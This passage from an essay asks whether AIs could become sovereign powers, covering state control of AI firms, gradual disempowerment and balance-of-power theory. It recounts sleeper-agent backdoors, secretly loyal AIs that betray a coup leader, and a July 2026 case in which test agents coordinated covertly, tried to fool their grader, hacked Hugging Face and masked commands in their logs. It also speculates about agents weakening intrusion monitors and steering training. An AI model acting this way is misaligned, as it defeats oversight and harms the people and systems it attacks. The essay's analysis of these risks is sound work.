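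All this makes it unlikely that a Chinese company could become sovereign while the Communist Party remained strong. But the party has mostly preferred not to run AI companies itself. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are private companies that compete hard with each other and with Alibaba. The campaign that began with Ant Group contributed to a fall of more than a trillion dollars in the market value of Chinese technology companies. In February 2025, Xi Jinping invited Ma, DeepSeek's founder and other businessmen to a meeting meant to restore their confidence. Beijing seems to have concluded that it needs the companies to be both obedient and competitive, which is close to what Washington wants.

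China's government has more control over its AI companies than over their models. It cannot recall the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have downloaded, for example. A government that wanted to be the only owner of a powerful AI would have to stop its companies from publishing weights.

### A coalition with fixed votes

Two or more governments could also take over AI development together. Forethought expects the American government to intervene in a private AGI project at some point, and fears that it would then hastily set up its own project without other countries. Forethought would rather have a coalition of democracies plan a joint project in advance. This view is tentative, and concerns only what would be desirable if the first AGI project might become a world government.

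The main aim of putting several governments in charge is to prevent a dictatorship. A company's AGI might obey its chief executive, who could then ignore the board and the shareholders. A single government might become authoritarian after it gained control. If several governments shared control and one became authoritarian, the others could resist.

Forethought proposes giving each member a fixed share of the votes. Under a rule of one vote per country, each of about a hundred small countries would have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. Under a rule of one vote per person, a country might gain votes after AGI by creating digital citizens. A country of 60 million people that doubled its population every year would overtake one of 340 million in about two and a half years. Fixed shares would stop such growth from adding votes, but they could become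 very unfair as populations changed.

The arrangement would also have a time limit, so that the members could write permanent rules later with AGI's help. The precedent is Intelsat, an international consortium that ran communications satellites. It began in 1964 under temporary agreements, and an American company held about 61 percent of it. Permanent agreements replaced these in 1973 and gave other countries more influence. This is encouraging, but the United States didn't have to give up military dominance to make Intelsat fairer. The member with the largest share of votes in an AGI project might have to, which would give it a much stronger reason to delay the renegotiation.

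The proposal leaves out most of humanity. Forethought defends this by arguing that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from a few hundred million people to all eight billion is a gain of only about one. The second step looks small only because the comparison counts in powers of ten, and it would bring in more than seven billion people. Forethought gives a better reason for caution about including everyone when it cites a survey of 24 countries, in which 64 percent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join.

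Countries left outside the coalition might steal the weights, take fewer safety precautions to catch up, or bomb the data centres. Forethought therefore proposes giving them a large part of the benefits and credible promises to respect their independence. If they believed the promises, the coalition might become the only AI power, but if China didn't, there would probably be at least two.

### Companies with shareholders everywhere

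Bostrom proposes a model he calls open global investment, in which one or more companies would build AGI, and people and governments anywhere could buy their shares. Each company's home government would still regulate it and could block a dangerous product, but would promise not to seize the company or impose special taxes on it. Bostrom regards the present situation as a rough version of this and doesn't claim the ideal version would be good in every way. His main point is that his model would be quicker and easier to set up than a new international body.

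He argues that a nationalised American project would be less representative than it sounds, because it would leave out the roughly 95.8 percent of the world's people who live outside the United States. He compares the two forms of ownership using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. The coefficient is roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings, and would be about 0.96 for an AGI project owned equally by all Americans and by nobody else.

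The gap is small, and shareholdings are a poor measure of power, because a company could sell shares to half the world and leave control with a handful of people. One of Bostrom's examples has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Suppose founders held 1 percent of the shares, all in the strongest class, and everyone else held the weakest. The founders would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom meant the figures only as an illustration, and he would like votes as well as profits to be widely spread.

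Wide ownership of AI companies might make countries less desperate to race, because a Chinese pension fund could profit from an American company's success. The export controls of 2026 suggest this reassurance could be weak. If foreigners had owned a third of Anthropic that June, they would still have lost access to its best models along with everyone else. Bostrom expects governments to restrict sales in this way and rivals such as China to keep their own projects.

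To protect investors, he suggests moving some data centres and weights abroad and letting foreign governments help switch off American data centres. For example, nine countries could each hold a digital key and regularly send a signal to the data centres, which would keep running as long as at least four signals arrived. Six countries would have to withhold their signals to shut them down. This would discourage Washington from seizing the company.

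Those protections would also help a company, or an AI running it, that refused to obey anyone. Assets spread over ten countries are harder to seize whether or not the owner is honest. The foreign keys are an exception, since they would let governments shut the company down, but only if six of the nine agreed and nobody had removed the mechanism. Bostrom's proposal therefore makes it less likely that sovereign AIs would grow out of states, and somewhat more likely that they would grow out of companies.

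### Why governments might be too late

Governments can stop a company much faster than they can learn to run one. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its models with one letter, but the executive order of 2 June gave officials 60 days to develop tests for deciding which models needed review, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The table uses the earlier calculation of a leader's advantage to estimate roughly how much AI ability would grow while a government completed each step.

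| Step | Time | If ability doubles every 6 months | If it doubles every 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing the June export controls | Hours | Almost none | Almost none |
| Reviewing a new model | Up to 30 days | 1.1 times | 4.4 times |
| Designing the tests | 60 days | 1.3 times | 20 times |
| Removing Claude from the Pentagon | Up to 180 days | 2 times | About 7,000 times |

At the slower pace, a government could manage all of these in time. At the faster one, by the time it finished reviewing a model, the company would have another more than four times as able in its laboratory. Bostrom compares governing AI through ordinary regulation to managing a military campaign by issuing regulations, when commanders in the field have to use their own judgement. He suggests a permanent task force of officials and technical experts that meets the company regularly, or even government representatives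 inside it. That would look much like soft nationalisation, so a fast intelligence explosion might push even his approach toward it.

A government may also not want to slow a company down. Trump said he hadn't signed the May version of the order because the United States was ahead of China and he didn't want to do anything "to get in the way of that lead", PBS reported. Any government in a race could use the same excuse. Politics could overcome this reluctance. In October 2026, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) replies in effect that people have called for sweeping political control of every major new technology. Amodei told an interviewer that he was uncomfortable with private companies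 building AI but preferred some form of joint governance to control by the government alone, according to *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026).

Dependence on an AI company could stop a government from acting against it, even if the government wanted to. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and xAI offered it other models. If one company had been years ahead of the rest, excluding it would have deprived the military of its best tool. A government therefore has the most power over AI companies while several of them compete, and would lose much of it by waiting until one had won.

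Companies could also move abroad, but this is difficult. Manus, a company that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. Within weeks, China's commerce ministry said it would review whether the sale complied with China's export rules. An American company that tried to leave would face similar rules on its weights and chips, and many of its engineers might stay behind. If it succeeded, it would still be in another state's territory, though that state might be weaker than the company.

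The last obstacle is keeping the researchers. The American government's ordinary pay scale ends at about $200,000 a year, and leading AI researchers can earn many times that. The government could seize a company's computers and weights, but it couldn't force the researchers to do good work, and many might resign. This obstacle would shrink as AI systems did more of the research, since the government would acquire those systems along with the computers. But if hardly any officials understood the work, the government would have to rely on the same systems to judge whether the takeover had succeeded.

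## How could final authority pass from people to an AI?

People still have final authority in a company that no government can control, and in a government that has absorbed every AI company in its territory, so neither is yet a sovereign AI. Either could become one only if the people in charge lost the ability to overrule their AI. They could give up that ability gradually by delegating decisions to AI, a small group could lose it after using obedient AIs to seize a country, or AIs could take final authority for themselves.

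Outsiders might not notice if final authority passed to an AI. A president who always follows an AI's advice looks the same whether or not he could refuse it. British monarchs lost much of their authority this way. A bill still needs the monarch's assent to become law, and no statute ever abolished the power to refuse it. But no monarch has refused since Queen Anne in 1708, and one who tried today would cause a crisis.

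### Handing decisions over step by step

People could delegate authority to an AI so gradually that no single step looked important. The AI would first advise them, then carry out their decisions, then make decisions itself. Eventually, people would be unable to reverse its decisions without unbearable loss. The table gives invented examples.

| Stage | In a company | In a government | Cost of taking the work back |
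|---|---|---|---|
| The AI advises | It suggests prices and managers set them | It drafts a budget and ministers rewrite it | Almost none |
| It carries out decisions | It orders supplies within a limit | It assesses taxes and pays benefits | Months of hiring and training |
| It decides | It chooses products, suppliers and staff | It sets tax rates and directs the police | Years of worse decisions |
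| People can't reverse its decisions | Nobody else can run the factories | Nobody else can run the army or the power grid | Bankruptcy, or defeat in war |

By this standard the Pentagon had not gone far with Claude by 2026, since it could turn to other companies' models.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could go through all these stages without any AI plotting against them. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need human work. Kulveit and colleagues think this need matters more than it seems, and that people overlook it because no society has ever done without human work.

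Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and labour's share stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Most consumers have money because somebody needs their labour. If AI did nearly all the work, most of that money would go to whoever owned the AI, and businesses would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Competition would also move decisions to AI, because a firm whose managers checked every purchase would be slower than a rival that let its AI buy without approval. At first people might grow richer while their share of economic power shrank. Later, AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy.

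Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. Now AIs can write, recommend and repeat ideas too. In early 2023, a moody and sometimes hostile character calling itself Sydney emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Users posted its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Other companies' models could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it. If people also got most of their news and advice from AIs, they would rely on AIs when deciding how much more to delegate to them.

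Governments depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers, and apply the law as officials. AI could replace people in all three roles. Ministers might keep their posts but ask an AI which laws to pass, how to word them, and what existing laws mean. Some remedies would make the problem worse. For example, if a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for money when it no longer needed them.

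The main criticism of this argument is that people in it hardly fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that all the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' account speeds up the decline. He expects conflict, and thinks it could start well before AI is powerful enough to justify it. The expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval on its own, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. He also cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares technology to an open door that people can decide not to go through.

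Some evidence supports this view. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days, partly over automation, and their next contract restricted fully automated machinery. Regulation can also keep competition from pushing people out. Autopilots do most of the flying on a long flight, but regulators require airlines to carry at least two pilots, so no airline can undercut the others by carrying none.

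These examples also show the limits of resistance. The dockworkers won because the ports couldn't operate without them, and a strike by people whose work an AI already does would achieve little. The rule about pilots works because a regulator can enforce it on every airline in its airspace, but no regulator can stop an army from automating in response to a neighbour that has done so. Resistance therefore seems likely to work best in the first two rows of the table, and better within countries than between them.

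Delegation also need not produce a sovereign AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual shift in which every AI might follow its local instructions while no person or AI controls the overall result. If a thousand unconnected AIs each ran an office, people would have little power, but no AI would have final authority. For an AI to become sovereign, one unified system would have to make enough of the important decisions, which might happen if a government bought its tax, police and defence software from the same developer.

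### Should people ever hand over the decisions?

Handing some decisions to AI could be right, and one way to set a limit would be to hand over only those that people can take back. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates, partly because politicians are tempted to cut them before elections, and Parliament can reclaim that power with an ordinary law. Another limit, probably a worse one, would be to let AI complete tasks but not govern society. This works well for driving a car, where a passenger trusts the car with his life, but legislators set the speed limit and he can get out at the next corner. It works less well for keeping a country supplied with electricity or winning a war, which could require an AI to govern much of society along the way.

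The best argument for giving an AI final authority is that if it reliably made better decisions than people, more people would die if humans kept the final say. But people would have to judge its reliability on matters it understood better than they did, and they might not be able to undo a mistake. If they waited, they could still hand over the decisions later. Waiting would be much harder, though, for a country whose enemy had already put an AI in charge of its army.

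### Coups without soldiers

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag lawmakers out. The soldiers held back, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within hours.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines what could happen if a leader no longer needed such soldiers. Even dictators today rely on large numbers of people to fight, govern and work for them. With sufficiently advanced AI, one person could replace them all with machines loyal only to him. In one scenario, a government under foreign threat hurriedly buys robot soldiers. The manufacturer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state but doesn't make clear which comes first, so in some circumstances they obey an illegal order.

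An AI's loyalty could also be secret. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has replaced his researchers with obedient AIs. He tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models do the same to their successors. Eventually an army buys robots that pass every test and later carry out a coup. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed part of this on a small scale in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 but insert flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

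A small group might not need the army's consent if nobody else had AI as good as theirs. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system. The copies could design weapons in secret or hack the army's robots. The group wouldn't have to control most of the armed forces, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest didn't intervene.

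All this requires AI well beyond what existed when Forethought wrote, and most of it requires armies and governments to depend on AI first. Forethought thinks precautions could make the risk very low. Governments could buy military AI from several independent suppliers and make sure no one person commanded enough of it for a coup. Developers could train their models to refuse to help, and let outsiders check them for secret loyalties. A leader who already had great power might remove some of these protections, but he would have to do so before he had robots, while he still needed people to carry out his orders.

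Immediately after a successful coup, the dictator would make the final decisions and the AIs would obey him, so the country would not yet have a sovereign AI. But Forethought notes that if the AIs had only been pretending to share his aims, they might seize power themselves after helping him take it. By then he would have dismissed the soldiers, engineers and officials who could have helped him control the AIs.

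An AI that remained loyal to a dictator could still become sovereign when he died. Forethought warns that coup leaders could use AI to pursue their goals far into the future. After his death, the dictator could no longer clarify his instructions, so the AI would have to interpret them in situations he had never imagined, and nobody could overrule it. Courts do something similar when they interpret an old will, but a court has a legislature above it. Even while he was alive, a dictator might learn everything about his country from the AI that ran it. He could test whether he was still in charge by ordering the AI to do something it had advised against, but he would need a way to check that it had obeyed without relying on the AI itself.

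### The agents of July 2026

An AI could also take power without anyone's help. The closest thing to evidence about this is an incident at OpenAI, although the AIs involved were trying to cheat on a test, not take power.

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back hidden data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how some of the agents responded. OpenAI had intended to isolate them from each other, but they installed software from the same internal store, and one agent used the store to set up a message board. About 1,200 agents joined the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files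 in less than a week.

Within hours the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task. As far as METR could tell, simply submitting it would have worked, because the scoring program didn't read the records of their work. But the agents expected that it would, and that it would disqualify them, so they started several research projects on how to fool it. One agent coordinated hundreds of others. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the rest could learn from the results.

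About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took full control of one, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. Some later turned to OpenAI's own systems. The agents also learned to disguise one command as another in their records, and METR found signs of this in about 7 percent of the records it examined.

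These agents had no computers, income or weapons of their own, and would have failed every part of the test for sovereignty. Nothing in METR's account suggests they wanted to govern anyone. On 12 July many of their runs ended at once, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and the attack lost all the main coordinators METR had identified. The next day Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.

The incident is better evidence on whether separate AIs can act as one. Agents with different tasks agreed on common projects within days, and some accepted losses for the group, something many human organisations struggle to achieve. But they also got in each other's way and sometimes quarrelled. They also had a strong reason to cooperate, since a trick that fooled the scoring program would help all of them. A few days of cooperation doesn't show that thousands of AIs would stay united for years while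 governing a country.

To gain real power, such agents would have to keep running after their tasks ended and find computers to run on. The easiest place might be inside the AI company, which already pays for chips and electricity. Agents hidden there could try to influence training so that the next models shared their aims, and to weaken the software that watched for intruders. If the company kept handing its work over to AI, these agents might end up running the company, and then anything that governments had delegated to its models. This is speculation. The agents in July were hiding only from a scoring program, so nobody knows how well they could have hidden from people.

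### Companies without people

A company can delegate more than a government can, because it has fewer people to consult and no voters. According to the essay on Edge, boards already routinely delegate, and investment banks' trading programs replaced human day-traders years ago.

In his 2016 Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagined this trend taken to its end at a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor with a design program, its workers with robots and its chief executive with an algorithm, and each change increases its profits. Then an automated investment fund buys the shares. Finally, the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies, so the company no longer has human customers. The economy keeps growing but no longer benefits anyone.

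Alexander raised the main objection to this himself. Companies exist because somebody wants what they sell, and even if funds own funds that own companies, the ultimate owners should be human. Two companies could in theory keep each other going forever, one turning steel into mining robots and the other using the robots to mine more steel, but nobody would have a reason to set them up. But he thought people could still lose control by accident, through a long chain of companies that each slightly misunderstood what the one before wanted. As a rough illustration, if each of a hundred links preserved 99 percent of the intention it received, about 37 percent of the original would be left.

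People might also create a company without owners on purpose. Alexander's example is a rich philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to support mathematical research. He thought that this would matter little, since a charity with 0.1 percent of the world's money would have only 0.1 percent of the influence. That share could grow, however, if the charity reinvested nearly everything. If its wealth grew faster than everyone else's by a factor of 1 + *g* each year, it would own half the total after:

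*t* = ln 999 ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

This takes about 350 years if *g* is 2 percent, and about 72 years if it is 10 percent. A government could tax the charity long before then, unless the charity had also gained influence over the government.

Alexander worried that such companies would be hard to regulate. He imagined an automated taxi service that ran on digital currency and paid a bounty to anyone who lent it computing power. The police could arrest the programmer, but they couldn't close the service without arresting every driver and passenger. A case from the year he wrote suggests that people had more control than he feared. The DAO, an investment fund that ran on computer code and its members' votes, lost about $50 million in digital currency to a hacker. Within weeks, most of the people who ran the underlying network agreed to change its records and return the money. Alexander didn't expect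 an economy of such companies to develop, because he thought superintelligence would emerge from a laboratory first.

Argentina may create a legal basis for companies without people. In May 2026 President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill to create a category of AI-operated businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Under the bill, a "non-human corporation" could sign contracts and hold assets, with or without human shareholders. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that the bill would replace a 1972 companies law, and lists objections about liability, money laundering and jobs. An opinion piece on Apolitical says Milei named the East India Company as his model.

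Under Argentina's plan for AI-run companies, even the most autonomous kind of company would still need a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature (Stanciuc, 2026, *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*). Forming the company would also require a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations. The government could presumably pursue that person if the company broke the law at the start.

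The bill has moved slowly. On 24 June the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, told senators there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra (2026), in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The historian Yuval Noah Harari had already warned against the plan and got into a public dispute with Milei, according to Gestión's *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica* (2026). The governing party revived the committee debate on 11 August (Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*). In late September it was still a bill, and experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it an unprecedented leap into the void.

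If the bill passed, only the authorities would be entitled to replace the management of a company with no shareholders or change its aims. That would be a real step towards an AI with resources of its own. But the company would own its assets only under Argentine law, and Argentina could change the law or send the police. An AI that gained complete control of a company would still have to free the company from the state.

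### War, taxes and the state

An AI that gained complete control of a state would have no police above it. It would also take over an army, a territory and probably a seat at the United Nations. A government might never delegate that much power to an AI, but the strongest pressure to do so would probably come from war.

The sociologist Charles Tilly summed up his account of European history in the phrase "war made the state and the state made war". Rulers needed money to win wars, so they built offices to collect taxes, and the stronger states that resulted could fight larger wars. Rulers also had to bargain with the people who paid. Charles I governed England for eleven years without Parliament, but in 1640 he had to summon it because he needed money to fight the Scots.

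Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, applies this idea to national AI programmes in the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore. Wang concedes that Tilly's theory fits Europe better than other places and may exaggerate the role of war, and so replaces war with outside pressure in general. Wang finds that the more sharply a country's leaders perceive competition over AI, the more they invest in the state's ability to raise resources, give orders, deliver services and gather information. This is plausible, but Wang judged leaders' perceptions largely from official speeches and documents, and a leader who already wants to spend on AI has a good reason to talk about foreign rivals. All four countries had also strengthened their states, so the comparison can't show what happens where leaders feel no pressure.

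Wang expects competition over AI to make states stronger, while Kulveit and colleagues use Tilly's work to explain why stronger states might stop listening to their citizens. Both could be right. Rulers gave people schools and votes partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. A state that fought with machines and taxed data centres would not need those workers or soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that live on oil revenue, which can often keep order by handing out money instead of sharing power.

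A state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes won't necessarily abandon them. Norway found a large oil field in 1969 and became very rich, but it remained a democracy, probably because it had already been one for decades. However, Norway still depends on its citizens to staff its ministries, courts and army, which helps protect them from being abandoned. Citizens of an AI-run state would lack that protection too.

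By Tilly's argument, an AI might also gain authority without a coup. A ruler who needs something to win a war has to bargain with whoever can supply it, as the English king did with Parliament in 1640. In a future war, the supplier might be an AI company, or an AI with its own aims, which could ask for more chips or less oversight in return for its help. No AI has made such a bargain, and an AI that only followed instructions would have no reason to seek one.

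Militaries already delegate some decisions to machines because people are too slow to make them. Since about 1980, American warships have carried Phalanx, a gun that can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. A missile flying just above the waves may leave the crew only seconds to react. Jamming is another reason to delegate. A drone that loses its radio link can't receive its pilot's orders, so both sides in the war in Ukraine have developed drones that can follow a target on their own for the last part of the flight. In both cases people still choose where the weapon is used and for what purpose, and the machine controls only how it carries out the final steps.

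Human approval can also become a formality while it is still officially required. In 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli officers had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli army replied that Lavender was only a database and that analysts had to examine each target independently. If Abraham's account is right, Lavender was officially an adviser, as in the first row of the table, but for some targets its role was close to the one in the third row.

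## Would sovereign AIs balance one another's power as states do?

A sovereign AI might have two dozen neighbours as independent as itself, as states have had for centuries. Realists, who are the most pessimistic about this arrangement, think fear drives states to arm and to combine against any state that threatens to dominate. Other scholars think shared rules, trade or friendship can calm that fear. All of them had states in mind, so each account relies on facts about states that may not hold for AIs.

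### What realists expect

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) sets out the best-known version of realism. No authority above states will rescue a victim, so each state must protect itself, which realists call self-help. If one state grows strong enough to threaten the rest, they balance against it by building up their own forces or forming alliances. Seven coalitions fought France between 1792 and 1815, and their members often had little in common except fear of France. Waltz thought balancing required only anarchy and states that want to survive.

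Self-help can produce an arms race even if nobody wants a war, because what one state does to protect itself can make its neighbours less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. When Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898, Britain, which imported most of its food, built more battleships in response, and many Germans concluded that they needed their fleet even more. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones. The second condition applies strongly to data centres, since one could plan hospital rotas one day and design missiles the next without looking any different from outside.

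Waltz thought states mostly want enough power to be safe. John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that states can never know how much is enough, so they seek as much as they can get. He derived this from five assumptions, some of which fit sovereign AIs better than others.

| Mearsheimer's assumption | Fit with great powers | Possible fit with sovereign AIs |
|---|---|---|
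| No authority stands above them | Good | True by definition |
| Each can do the others serious harm | Good | Good, if only through computer attack |
| None can be sure what the others intend | Good | Weaker, if AIs can inspect each other's code |
| Survival is their main goal | Good | Unclear |
| They act rationally | Fair | Perhaps better, but untested |

Inspecting an AI's code would help only if the inspector could understand it and knew it was the code actually running. Even then, the AI's intentions might change the next time it trained itself.

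The assumption about survival matters more, because Waltz's theory needs it too. Nearly everyone who runs a state wants the state to continue. An AI built for some purpose would want to survive mainly because it couldn't otherwise pursue that purpose. That reason is strong if every other power wants something different, but weak if another would pursue the same purpose equally well. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs agree to be replaced by a successor that serves a mixture of their goals, which rival great powers hardly ever do.

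States don't always balance either. After 1991 the United States had by far the strongest armed forces in the world, and no coalition formed against it. The political scientist William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that its lead was too large for anyone to challenge. Stephen Walt had argued in 1987 that states balance against threats rather than power alone, and the United States probably seems less threatening because oceans separate it from most other countries. If Wohlforth is right, AIs might submit to a leader that was far enough ahead. But oceans don't protect against computer attacks, so if Walt is right, AIs might be quicker to balance than states are.

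### Rules, trade and friendship

Robert Keohane accepted many of the realists' premises in *After Hegemony* (1984) but was more hopeful about cooperation. States often fail to cooperate because they can't see what others are doing, or because negotiating every issue from scratch takes too much effort. Institutions can help by collecting information, setting standards, and bringing the same governments together year after year, so that a government that cheats today suffers for it later. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has no troops, but its inspectors tell its members a good deal about each other's nuclear programmes.

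Sovereign AIs could exchange data and negotiate much more easily than governments, which would remove some of the obstacles Keohane had in mind. But they would still need a reason to care about later dealings. An AI that expected to be a hundred times stronger in a year would lose little by cheating now, because the others would soon be unable to punish it. Keohane's argument therefore applies best to a world in which AIs improve slowly.

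Trade gives powers a reason to avoid war, but not a reliable one. Germany was one of Britain's largest trading partners in 1913 and went to war with it the next year. Dependence on trade can also be a reason to attack. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and Japan went to war partly to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. An AI that bought its chips abroad might likewise want to seize the factories that made them.

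Alexander Wendt denied that anarchy has any fixed effect. He titled a 1992 article "Anarchy is what states make of it", and later remarked that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. He argued that states under anarchy can treat each other as enemies, as rivals who accept each other's right to exist, or as friends, and that they learn these roles over decades from how others treat them. Wendt came to expect a world state.

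AIs might begin with such roles rather than learn them. Developers train their models on much the same internet text, and some train them on other models' answers, so sovereign AIs might resemble each other more than France and Germany do. OpenAI's agents cooperated within days in July 2026, though they were all trying to beat the same test.

Similar goals don't guarantee friendship. According to an old story, Francis I of France said that he and the emperor Charles V agreed completely, because they both wanted Milan. Two AIs that both want clean oceans have a common interest, but they would be in conflict if each wanted to own the most chips, however similar their training. An AI's attitude to its neighbours could also change overnight if it retrained itself or an enemy tampered with its training data, whereas friendships between states seldom collapse that fast.

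### Two powers or twenty-four

Waltz thought a world with two great powers was safer than one with several. Each of the two knows its main enemy, and neither depends much on its allies. With several powers, a state may leave a danger for others to deal with, as Britain, France and the Soviet Union all did at times with Germany in the 1930s, or an ally may drag it into a war, as happened in 1914.

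Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued the opposite in 1964. Two countries that oppose each other on one issue may need each other on another, which makes it harder for the world to split into two hostile camps. Attention was also part of their argument. With *n* powers, the number of pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

and each power can give each of the others, on average, only 1/(*n* − 1) of the attention it has for foreign affairs. Deutsch and Singer guessed that a conflict was unlikely to escalate far if it took up less than a tenth of a government's attention.

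| Powers | Pairs | Average attention to each rival | Possible alliances of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 26 |
| 12 | 66 | 9% | 4,083 |
| 24 | 276 | 4% | About 16.8 million |

By this rule, a world of 12 equal powers would already be fairly safe. But attention is scarce for states because their foreign ministries have limited staff, whereas a sovereign AI could assign a thousand copies of itself to each of its 23 rivals. The argument about overlapping interests applies better to AIs, if they need different things from each other.

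Waltz's worry about miscalculation would also remain. A computer can list 16.8 million possible alliances in moments, but predicting which will form requires knowing what each member expects the others to do.

History gives little help in choosing between the two views. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but they are only one pair, and both had nuclear weapons for most of their rivalry. In 1972 Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey compared the concentration of power among the major states with the amount of war those states fought between 1820 and 1965. More concentrated power went with more war in the nineteenth century and less war in the twentieth.

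A world of 24 sovereign AIs might also behave as if it had far fewer. In the earlier illustration, four of them own 70 percent of the chips, so the effective number of powers is under eight. Most of the danger might lie in the six pairs among those four.

### How AIs differ from states

A state that wants more soldiers than it has people must wait about 18 years for a new generation to grow up, whereas an AI with spare computers could copy itself in minutes. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) therefore expect national power to depend on how capable a country's AI is and how many chips it can run on. Rivals could estimate the number of chips from electricity use and cooling equipment, but an AI could become more capable without any visible change.

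Copying would also let a conqueror gain more from conquest. People in an occupied country can strike, hide food or join a resistance, but captured chips would run copies of the conqueror as well as they had run the old owner, unless the old owner had locked or destroyed them first.

Fast growth could leave the others too little time to balance. Suppose a power starts with a share *s* of the world's resources, and its resources keep doubling relative to everyone else's. It becomes as strong as all the others together after this many doublings:

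log₂((1 − *s*) ÷ *s*)

Each great power in the earlier illustration has 17.5 percent of the world's chips, which gives about 2.2 doublings. If each doubling takes a year, the others have about 27 months to notice, agree on a response and act. If each doubling takes two months, they have four and a half months. European states sometimes needed longer than that. Prussia stayed out of the coalition against Napoleon in 1805, and he crushed its army the next year before much Russian help could arrive. AIs might agree on an alliance within seconds, but they would still need time to build and move weapons.

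Territory protects a state partly by giving it room to retreat. Russia gave up Moscow in 1812 and still won the war. An AI with 40 sites in a dozen countries would have a different kind of protection, because an attacker would have to hit all of them at about the same time. Sites abroad would also discourage war, because two AIs with data centres inside each other's borders would both lose some as soon as they fought. This would work only if both had about as much to lose, since an AI with most of its hardware in a rival's territory would be at that rival's mercy.

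Nobody knows whether attack or defence would have the advantage between such powers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe possible inventions that would favour an attacker, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure, or sensors that reveal where nuclear submarines are hiding. A perfect missile shield could be just as dangerous, because its owner could attack without fearing retaliation. The same software discovery can serve attack or defence, since an AI that finds a flaw in a common program can break into everyone else's systems or repair its own. It could reassure its neighbours by telling them about the flaw, but they could then fix it, and the AI could no longer use it against them.

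Mistaken beliefs about attack and defence can be dangerous too. In 1914 most European generals thought the attacker had the advantage, which gave them a reason to move first. Trenches and machine guns then stopped most of their offensives on the Western Front.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think states could restrain each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering an attack.

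Their reasoning begins with a state that tries to build an AI strong enough to dominate the world. Its rivals have a reason to stop the project, because they would be at the state's mercy if it succeeded and in danger if it lost control of the AI. They use spies to follow the project's progress and warn that they will act if it goes too far. They might start by secretly sabotaging training runs and, if that failed, bomb the data centres. A state that expects to lose its project this way has little reason to start it.

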